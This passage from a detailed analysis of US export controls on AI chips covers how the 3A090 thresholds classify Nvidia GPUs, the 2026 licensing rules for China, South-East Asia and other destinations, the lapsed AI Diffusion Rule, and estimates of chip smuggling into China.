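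### Five chips

The table applies the thresholds to five Nvidia data-centre chips, using dense speeds.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Silicon, mm² | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H200 (2024) | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
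| L4 (2023) | 242 × 8 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |

The V100's TPP is between 1,600 and 2,400, so the entry would cover it only if its density were at least 3.2. Its density is 2.5, so it falls instead under 3A991, a much less restrictive entry for chips that do at least 8 trillion operations a second. Exporters of those chips generally need a licence only for a few heavily sanctioned countries, unless the buyer or the intended use is a problem.

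The A100's TPP is 4% over the 4,800 threshold. Its performance density is also just over the 5.92 threshold, so it would be in 3A090.a even if its TPP were slightly lower. If it were below both thresholds, it would move to 3A090.b. A chip of its size is outside 3A090 only if its TPP is under 2,400, less than half the A100's. The 9,600 A100s that a dealer listed on eBay in October are therefore in the same legal category as H100s.

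The H100 is more than three times over the line, and so is the H200, whose extra memory does not enter the calculation.

The L4 is a small, low-power card with about an eighth of the H100's speed. Its TPP is slightly lower than the V100's, but it falls in the strictest category because it reaches that speed with about a third as much silicon. If Nvidia had designed and marketed it for gaming PCs, 3A090 would not apply, because the entry exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not meant for data centres.

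The L4 and V100 also show that the thresholds only loosely track how useful a chip is for inference. The V100 is outside 3A090 but may generate answers faster for a single user, because it can read its memory at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 300 for the L4. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the thresholds ignore memory size and bandwidth.

Nvidia exploited this with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of 2.9, just outside the entry. Its memory is faster than the H100's. A chip outside the entry can still need a licence. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

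Servers containing these chips are also controlled. A companion entry, 4A090, covers any computer with a chip that meets the 3A090.a limits, so it applies to all 1,250 servers in the example shipment. To avoid the controls by offering a slower chip, an exporter would have to go back to the V100, which is nine years old, has at most 32 gigabytes of memory and is far outside the mid-life range.

### Age, wear and resale

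3A090 does not refer to a chip's date of manufacture, hours of use, price or previous owners. Wear has no effect because the rule uses the chip's highest theoretical speed, which is presumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. An H100 that overheats and runs at half speed still has a TPP of 15,832. Capping the chip's speed in software would probably not lower its classification either, since the hardware could still run faster. Permanently disabling part of the processor might, but the owner would want BIS to confirm that before shipping, and the chip would lose much of the computing power the buyer is paying for.

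A chip keeps its classification when it is resold, although the change of parties can affect whether the sale needs a licence. An Indian operator could resell its H100s as ordinary computer equipment only if BIS raised the thresholds.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

When BIS introduced the 4,800 threshold in October 2022, Nvidia's best chip had 3.3 times that performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures imply that the best chip in 2025, the B300, has a TPP of about 56,000, nearly 12 times the threshold. Of the Nvidia data-centre GPUs they studied, none released before 2019 meets the 2022 or 2025 criteria, while most of those from 2020 onwards do. The controlled category has grown from a few leading products to almost everything in a modern data centre.

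They also calculated the gap between the best chip available in America and the best one that could go to restricted countries. It was 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule and 23.6-fold under the thresholds in force in 2025, when the best exportable chip was the H20. After the US government agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, the gap returned to 3.54-fold, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which the 2022 rule had allowed. The change was smaller when measured by TPP per dollar, from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold.

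These comparisons use peak ratings and probably overstate the practical difference. Much of the B300's lead over the H200 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which helps only with models that can use it. The comparisons also assume that the controls work and that nobody outside US jurisdiction sells a comparable chip.

The US government deliberately left the threshold unchanged. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed as large a lead as possible in some technologies, including advanced chips. A fixed threshold lets that lead grow as American chips improve, whereas one that rose every year would keep it constant.

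Regulators raised the performance limits in earlier computer controls as technology improved. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Expansion of License Exception CIV Eligibility for "Microprocessors" Controlled by ECCN 3A001* (1999) made faster processors eligible for export without a licence, "consistent with technological changes". The agency's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which replaced the speed formula and set new limits after an agreement among the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The limit for whole computers rose from 0.75 "weighted teraflops" in 2006 to 70 by 2023, a 93-fold increase.

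### Whether the thresholds should rise as chips age

The argument for raising the thresholds starts with the burden of controlling ordinary goods. As AI hardware advances, a fixed threshold covers chips that matter less and less to the most advanced AI work, yet each one may need the same legal review as the newest model. Companies that commented on the 2022 controls complained that small firms either misunderstood the rules or avoided legitimate sales to be safe. BIS disputed that the rules were so complex but simplified the test.

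The related argument that foreign suppliers will fill the gap depends on how many chips they can make as well as how powerful those chips are. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, so China can already make a chip well above 4,800. But they also cite estimates that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. A partner country refused H100s may find a Chinese chip with comparable specifications but be unable to buy 10,000 of them.

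The main objection to testing one chip at a time is that the test ignores quantity, so the result is the same for a university that wants 50 chips and a broker who wants 50,000. The 10,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 158 million, equal to roughly 2,800 B300s. Training a very large model would be harder on the older chips, but for inference their disadvantage is mostly higher cost.

If BIS only raised the 4,800 threshold to 16,000, the A100 and H100 would both remain in 3A090.a because of their density. To release the H100, BIS would also have to raise the density limit above 19.4, which would free many smaller chips built with modern manufacturing.

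A change of that kind would remove the safeguards as well as the paperwork. BIS attaches conditions on customers, security and resale to licences, and would have far fewer ways to impose them without a licence requirement. The objection seems decisive against a general increase large enough to exempt H100s from licensing, but it is weaker against releasing small quantities. The AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, would have let most buyers outside arms-embargoed countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary licence. The November 2026 rule also counts total computing power, and limits remote access to 12 million TPP.

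Another option is to treat chip generations differently within the controlled category. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, discusses a tiered system for cloud computing. Blackwell-class chips would face the strictest checks and geographic limits, while older hardware would be more widely accessible. Members of the institute's working group thought this "quite doable" for overseas data centres, since the US government can attach the limits to the export itself. Applying the same idea to hardware sales would keep the H100 in 3A090 but make its licence easier to get.

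### The January 2026 rule for China

The US government has already eased licensing in this way for older chips sold to China. The law firm Pillsbury traces the policy to 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips there in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It kept the 3A090 thresholds but had officials review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal.

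To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, whereas 3A090 doesn't count memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and the H100 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. The B200 fails both tests, at 36,000 and 8,000.

The exporter must also meet a long list of conditions:

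- **Supply.** The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to US customers for use at home since the product's launch.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment on US soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
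- **Customers.** The chips may not go to military users or uses. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must describe the site's physical security and list intended remote users connected to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Models.** Cloud operators and their customers may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

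According to Tang and Tran, a second purpose of the laboratory visit is to bring chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as a tariff.

The supply and volume conditions seem to have been written for manufacturers. A cloud company selling used H100s could describe its buyer and have the chips tested, but it would struggle to report how many H100s Nvidia has shipped in America or to certify anything about factory capacity.

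Tang and Tran doubt that the customer conditions will work. They argue that once chips are in China, companies can redirect them or hide the real user behind shell companies, and that US inspectors have little power to check. They also cite an estimate that the volume limit would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make in 2026.

### What the United States has approved, and what has shipped

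BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records released by a House of Representatives committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a total of 800,000 approved out of 3.4 million requested.

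The decisions varied widely between buyers. Alibaba's suppliers asked to send it 950,000 chips and received permission for 75,000. Tencent's request for 150,000 was approved in full, although the company had been on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military since January 2025. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Case-by-case review can evidently lead to large refusals, but also to approvals that are hard to reconcile with strict screening.

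Far fewer chips have arrived. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

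Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China may have limited sales as much as the US did. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese regulators approved imports selectively and sometimes required companies to also buy domestic chips.

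### Licences for China and licences for partners

An American owner of 10,000 H100s can now apply to sell them to a company in Shenzhen, and officials will consider the application on its merits because the chips are old enough. Selling them to an operator in Indonesia, a partner country, also requires a licence unless the operator is American-owned, because the November 2026 rule added Indonesia to the destinations that need one.

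The contrast is less severe than it sounds because the 2023 rule told officials to presume approval for most destinations outside Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. A partner's application should therefore usually be easier. The two requirements also address different risks, since the Chinese user is named in the Chinese application but could be hidden in the Indonesian one.

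The treatment of Chinese companies abroad is harder to defend. Under the January rule, officials review the export of an H200 from the United States to Tencent in China case by case. If Tencent wants the same chip for its own data centre in Jakarta, they must apply a presumption of denial, though American inspectors could probably check that site more easily than one in China. The same presumption applies if an Indonesian owner wants to re-export the chip to China. The re-export rule at least has a clear purpose, since it stops companies from using partner countries to avoid the testing and volume limits.

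The SAFE Chips Act would also close the direct route. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts and Democratic Senator Chris Coons introduced the bill in December 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip more powerful than those they could already obtain. After that, the department would have to brief Congress before loosening the rules.

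The January rule gives officials discretion over older chips, which the bill would remove. That would make the policy more consistent, because officials could no longer license H100s or H200s for China while partner countries waited for their own licences. It would also fix the control threshold in law while the frontier is moving quickly, with no allowance for ageing chips until the 30 months were over.

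Congress does not appear to have passed the bill. BIS was still approving H200 licences in May 2026, and the licensing policy was still in place in November when Nvidia stopped shipping. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Its licence ban would not apply to sales to Indian, Saudi or Indonesian companies, so the example shipment would still depend on the rules for its destination.

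## Finding which licence a destination requires

Under the rules in force in December 2026, a US cloud company does not need a country licence (one required because of the chips' destination) to send 10,000 used H100s to India. It needs one to send them to Saudi Arabia, whoever receives them. It also needs one to send them to Indonesia if a local operator buys them, but not if the US company installs them in its own data centre there. The chips' age makes no difference in these cases.

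### The countries on the list

The November 2026 rule applies to 3A090 chips, including the H100. According to Morrison Foerster, it restores earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries and adds five more countries by name:

- **Country Group D:1** lists countries that raise national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan.
- **Country Group D:4** lists countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and several of its neighbours.
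- **Country Group D:5** lists arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
- **The five additions** are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The groups are much older than the AI chip controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended those controls, which had been aimed at China, to all three groups. Exporting a GPU to Saudi Arabia therefore requires a licence because the country is on a list about missiles, not because BIS has assessed its data centres. The 2023 rule exempted countries that were also on either of two lists of closer partners, so Israel needed no licence despite being in D:4. Singapore is also on one of those lists, but BIS has now named it individually.

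Exporters need no country licence for most other places, including Japan, India, western Europe and much of Africa and Latin America.

The requirement also covers re-exports to the listed countries and transfers within them. BIS still applies its controls worldwide to chips made abroad with US technology, so a French company selling its used H100s to a buyer in Jakarta needs the same US licence as a seller in Texas.

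### Why BIS added five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the risk of diversion as its one reason for all five. It calls this risk "higher-than-normal" in the summary of the rule and "unacceptable" a few pages later. The difference matters to an applicant because officials can manage a higher-than-normal risk with conditions, but an unacceptable one sounds like grounds for refusal.

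The four South-East Asian countries differ considerably. Thailand had the most awkward recent history, because reports in May had linked a Bangkok company involved in the country's national AI plans to alleged diversion. Singapore already had strong export controls. Malaysia had acted first, according to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, by requiring a permit from July 2025 to export high-performance US chips or move them through the country.

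Malaysia's permit did not keep it off the list. The permit controls chips that leave the country, so it does little about chips that stay there and serve Chinese customers. Even so, a government deciding whether to spend money on its own chip controls will notice that Malaysia acted fastest in the region and got the same treatment as its neighbours.

Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS never gives a specific reason for it, and suggests that the most likely one is a data centre for TikTok under construction at the port of Pecém. If that is right, BIS is worried about a company with Chinese roots using chips openly, which is a different problem from smuggling. BIS could have dealt with a single project by telling its suppliers directly that they needed a licence, as it did with Nvidia over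 the H20. A requirement for the whole country also affects Brazilian universities and banks that have nothing to do with Pecém.

### How BIS can add more

The Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. The consequences it lists for them include import restrictions, a lower status across the whole US export control system, and bans on exports to particular companies.

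Exporters may get very little warning. BIS published its press release on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster notes a conditional 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. An exporter sending 1,250 servers to India would probably ship them in batches over weeks or months, and a designation halfway through could leave half of them in Mumbai and half in Virginia. A sensible contract would say who bears the resulting loss.

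It is also hard to predict which country might be next. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so decisions about the list may depend on trade and diplomacy as well as on what BIS inspectors find. Controls can also be loosened. In July 2026, BIS announced that the Commerce Department was easing export controls for the United Arab Emirates.

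### How officials review an application

The 2023 policy is the best guide to how officials review applications for the country licence. They presume refusal for most arms-embargoed countries, and for companies from those countries that operate elsewhere. Since the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy in January 2026, however, they have reviewed exports of the H200 and weaker chips, including the H100, to China and Macau case by case. They presume approval for most other destinations. The November rule provides for case-by-case review of a different licence, which data centres need if they will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

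That presumption should cover Saudi Arabia. It probably also covers the five additions, because BIS put them in the same paragraph of the regulations as the older groups. But it would be strange for officials to call a country's diversion risk unacceptable and then approve most applications for it, so they may well keep the presumption and attach heavy conditions to licences.

A presumption of approval also does not guarantee a quick decision. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials were slowing down licences for large AI chip sales to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks. Those sales had the same presumption of approval. By November 2025 the politics had changed, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and G42, an Emirati one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Measured by TPP, each authorisation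 was about 12 times the size of the example shipment. The Saudi precedent is encouraging for a seller of H100s, but it followed months of negotiation between governments, which an ordinary cloud company cannot arrange.

Waiting for a licence costs little if the owner can keep renting out the chips. But an owner who has already unplugged 10,000 H100s to make room for newer GPUs loses up to $59 million in rent over 90 days, at October's rate of $2.74 per GPU-hour. That is more than a quarter of what the chips would have sold for at early-2026 resale prices. An owner should therefore apply for the licence before ordering the replacements.

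### The exemption for American companies

In the five added countries, exporters need no country licence if the chips are going to a company headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to report the transaction instead. BIS calls this report an "Exclusion Note" and warns that the filing instructions may change.

BIS learns from a report where the chips went, but a licence requirement also lets it refuse the shipment or set conditions first. The exemption therefore makes sense only if American companies are much less likely than others to lose or resell their chips. That seems reasonable for a large cloud company, which has assets and executives within reach of US courts and would be risking its whole business over one site. It is less obvious for a small start-up with an office in Delaware and all its servers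 in Johor.

The exemption depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, so foreign companies don't qualify, even those from friendly countries. A Japanese cloud company that opens a data centre in Jakarta needs a licence, and so does a joint venture whose ultimate parent is Indonesian, even if an American partner runs the machines. The exemption also doesn't pass to a later buyer. If a US company installs H100s in Jakarta and sells them to a local operator two years later, that sale is a transfer within Indonesia and needs a licence.

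As a result, American cloud companies have an advantage over local ones in five large markets, where they can expand by filing reports while local competitors wait for approval. This may not matter much to a government that only wants its citizens to have good AI services. But if it wants hardware under its own law and ownership, the rule makes that option slower than relying on American companies.

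### The example shipment, six ways

The table applies only to recipients that have no Chinese parent, are not on any US blacklist and will not supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Destination | Sold to a local operator | Moved to the US cloud company's own site |
|---|---|---|
| India | No country licence | No country licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| Indonesia | Licence | No licence, but the exporter must report |

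India is the easiest destination because it is in none of the three country groups. It used to be in D:4, but the United States removed it in 2011 as part of a wider strategic partnership. The US company could sell all 10,000 H100s to a Mumbai operator without applying to BIS for a licence, so BIS would have no licence to attach security conditions to. US law would still apply to the chips after the sale, and the operator would need a licence to resell them to a company in Riyadh or Jakarta.

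In Saudi Arabia, the licence requirement is the same whoever runs the data centre, because the exemption for American companies applies only to the five added countries. The same seems to have been true in the UAE, which, like Saudi Arabia, was in D:4. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had obtained Commerce Department licences to ship Nvidia chips to its own data centres there.

Indonesia is the only one of the three countries where the licence requirement depends on the recipient. BIS considers the diversion risk there unacceptable, yet an American company can send 10,000 H100s to its own site in Jakarta without a licence, while it needs one to send them to its own site in Riyadh. This is probably because BIS wrote the exemption for the new countries and left the old groups as they were. It could remove the inconsistency by extending the exemption to D:4, or by requiring American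 companies to apply for a licence in all of these countries.

The licence requirements also do not depend on how useful the shipment would be. India has the largest potential demand and the fewest legal obstacles, but it has so few because of decisions about missiles and diversion.

### Buyers with Chinese parents

A buyer's ownership can override everything in the table. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. If a Chinese group owned the Mumbai operator, the Indian sale would need a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of refusal.

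This requirement dates from November 2023. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The rule moved the requirement for the strongest chips into a new section of the regulations, alongside the new worldwide licence. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new parts, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed a year later that it did.

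Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as examples of places where an exporter cannot rely on the buyer's address alone. But BIS said that genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips, and were otherwise following the rules, did not have to stop using or servicing them, at least until further notice.

An exporter must trace a buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent. If an Indonesian company belongs to a holding company in Singapore, which in turn belongs to a parent in Shenzhen, the test applies to the Shenzhen parent. Because the test is based on ownership, it does not cover a locally owned operator whose best customers are Chinese. The November 2026 rule covers that case separately, through its controls on remote access.

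### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule would have applied the same licence requirement to India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. It required a licence for the most powerful AI chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* reports that the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but that companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Just before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

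Officials and journalists usually described the system as three tiers:

- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips for use there without a licence or a cap.
- **Tier 2** was roughly 120 other countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. Each had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials would presume approval until a country had used up its allowance and refuse applications after that.
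- **Tier 3** was the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, where officials would presume refusal.

A tier 2 country could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with the United States. Chips for validated end users (data-centre operators that BIS approves in advance) did not count towards the allowance.

Buyers outside tier 3 could each order up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards their country's allowance. The White House said at the time that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below that limit.

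The example shipment comes to 158 million TPP. That is nearly six times the small-order limit, so it would have needed a licence, and it would have used a fifth of the recipient country's three-year allowance. That allowance was tight for an ambitious country. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster already had three times as many H100s as a tier 2 country could import under the basic cap by the end of 2027.

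### How a TPP cap treats old chips

The limits were set in TPP, so the number of chips they allowed depended on the chip model. Dividing each limit by the TPP of one chip gives the numbers below. The last column is the combined memory bandwidth of all the chips allowed under the country cap.

| Chip | TPP | Chips under the country cap | Chips per buyer per year without a licence | Combined bandwidth under the cap, terabytes a second |
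|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 158,000 | 5,400 | 317,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 1,700 | 167,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 750 | 176,000 |

A country that filled its allowance with A100s would get more than three times as many chips as one that chose H100s, and nearly twice the total memory bandwidth. Since memory bandwidth often limits inference, the cap appears to favour old chips.

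Benchmarks suggest that a cap on total processing performance (TPP) allows more output from B200s than from H100s. On gpt-oss-120b, the small open model used in the earlier capacity estimates, a B200 produced 5.7 times as many tokens as an H100 but has only 2.3 times the TPP. A full allowance of B200s would therefore have produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as a full allowance of H100s. Much of the difference comes from how TPP treats 4-bit arithmetic. The B200 does twice as many operations a second at four bits as at eight, but the formula multiplies speed by bit length, so both come to 36,000. A model that can use 4-bit arithmetic therefore runs faster on a B200 without using more of the allowance.

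A100s filling the cap would probably have generated about a third fewer tokens than H100s, judging by tests of the same model with different prompts and software. The A100 chips alone would also have drawn up to 63 megawatts, compared with 35 for the H100s and 22 for the B200s.

A country with a TPP allowance and enough money should fill that allowance with the newest chips it can get, because each old GPU takes up room that would be better used for a newer one. A government that wanted to encourage exports of mid-life GPUs under a cap like this would have to count them at a discount or give them a separate allowance.

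The small-order exemption helped sellers of old chips more. A university could have bought 5,400 A100s a year without a licence. The eBay lot of 9,600 A100s comes to about 48 million TPP, so two buyers could have split it, or one buyer could have bought it over two calendar years.

### Why the rule failed, and the case for tiers

When BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, it said this was mainly because the rule would have burdened American companies and held back innovation, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster also describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

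The complaint about status was a strong one. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in tier 1, so Poland and Portugal, in tier 2, faced caps while Germany and Spain did not, although all four belong to the single market and NATO. Switzerland and Israel were also in tier 2. The tier grouped countries that had bought American weapons and joined American alliances for decades with states that had done neither.

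Industry argued that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. This argument was weaker in the short run, because Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia. But data centres last for decades, and a government that expects to run out of American chips in 2027 has a reason to start working with a second supplier now.

The best argument for the caps is that they limit the loss from dishonest buyers even when BIS can't identify them. A licensing officer who judges buyers one at a time will sometimes be fooled. With a cap, even if every buyer in a country turned out to be a front, the loss would stop at about 50,000 H100s plus whatever got through under the exemptions. The exemptions weakened that limit, since six shell companies, each ordering just under the small-order limit, could together have received more than 10,000 H100s in a year.

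A worldwide licence requirement also leaves smugglers with fewer countries to buy from. Under the present list, a broker who can no longer buy easily in Malaysia can try a country where exporters need no licence. BIS can add that country to the list, but the chips may be gone by the time it notices the problem.

Ranking the allies seems to have caused most of the diplomatic damage, while the caps provided most of the security benefit. BIS might have kept the caps without the ranking by applying one cap to every country outside the arms-embargoed group and raising it for those that signed security agreements. Very large importers such as Japan would then have had to negotiate, but no country would have been placed in a second tier.

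The old rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after May 2025, although BIS was not enforcing it. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. The November 2026 rule removed most of the old rule, including several licence exceptions and the controls on AI model weights. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturers.

Now that the small-order exemption is gone, an Indonesian university that wants one server with eight H100s needs the same type of licence as an operator that wants 1,250 servers. That is hard to justify on security grounds. Even if diverted to China, eight H100s would make no noticeable difference to its computing power, and reviewing the university's application takes time that officials could spend on the larger application.

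### The draft of early 2026

The Trump administration did consider a system based on size. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported on a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to almost every country, with demands that grew with the order:

- Up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, buyers would go through a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
- Above that, they would need clearance before applying for a licence, and might have to disclose their business plans or allow inspections.
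- Above 200,000 chips held by one company in one country, the host government would have to make security commitments and invest in American AI.

The reported steps were in GB300s, so the requirements for older chips would have depended heavily on how officials counted them. If they had converted older chips by TPP, the first step would have been about 3,500 H100s or 11,000 A100s, roughly twice the small-order limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. By this method, the example shipment, equivalent to about 2,800 GB300s, would have been in the middle band, and the eBay lot of A100s would have qualified for the simple review. If officials had instead counted every chip as one GB300, both would have been in the middle band, and a buyer of A100s would have faced the same demands as someone buying more than ten times as much computing power.

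The draft had no published ranking of allies, so it avoided the main diplomatic objection to the earlier rule. But it would have required licences for exports to tier 1 countries that had been largely exempt, and its demand for investment made it look more like a trade negotiation than a security measure. The Commerce Department withdrew it later in March. The November rule has neither the size steps nor the investment condition, and its country licences cover far fewer places.

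### The first weeks of the November rule

One week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told server makers that use its chips to halt deliveries to all four South-East Asian countries on the list, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) linked the halt to US efforts to stop Chinese companies from getting American AI technology in those countries. The reports did not mention Brazil.

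The law does not require a halt. Exporters can apply for licences, and shipments to American companies need only a report. Nvidia may be pausing while its partners apply and work out which customers are exempt. It may also have decided that the risk of supplying the wrong buyer is too great, in which case the halt could continue after that work is done. The licence requirement has had much the same effect as a ban, at least for a few weeks, even though it may carry a presumption of approval.

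Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and talking to US authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

The halt could make used GPUs more attractive in the region. An operator in Jakarta who cannot get new servers from Dell may offer more for H100s that an American cloud company already owns. That company would need the same licence from BIS to sell them, but not Nvidia's permission. The buyer would want to know whether Nvidia will still supply parts and support. H100s already in Indonesia would also gain value, but selling them to another local company now requires a licence too.

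BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. South-East Asian operators have clear grounds to ask it to exempt small orders and treat companies from allied countries like American ones. Until the rule changes, a US owner of 10,000 H100s has a strong reason to choose India over Indonesia, or to keep ownership of the chips and run the Indonesian site itself.

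## Judging the risk that exported chips end up in China

If a tenth of the example shipment reached China illegally, Chinese users would gain 1,000 H100s, or about 0.05% of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. One loss of that size would hardly matter, but fifty would, and so would a sale to a front company that sent on most of the chips. The licence rules sort buyers mainly by country, but in most of the large alleged smuggling cases the clearest warning was a little-known company ordering far more chips than it had any obvious use for.

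### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases and sellers they can find. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though they considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

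Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B200 counts as 2.3.) The figure combines two estimates. One starts from cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for false or overstated allegations, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells.

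The case-based estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. Suppose that 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of the alleged total, reached China. If investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, which is roughly Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 564,000. If they have found 80%, it falls to 176,000, and if they have found 10%, it rises to 1.4 million. Epoch AI chose its central value partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling much. The seller-based estimate needs a much smaller correction for hidden trade and comes out at 700,000, but sellers may exaggerate, and two brokers may advertise the same servers.

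In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia's high-end GPUs had entered China in three months (cited in Lee and Li, *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*). Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

The largest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which tracks the production and destination of AI chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, at one per kilowatt. Once cooling and other overheads are included, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or about 880,000 B200s with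 the computing power of 2 million H100s.

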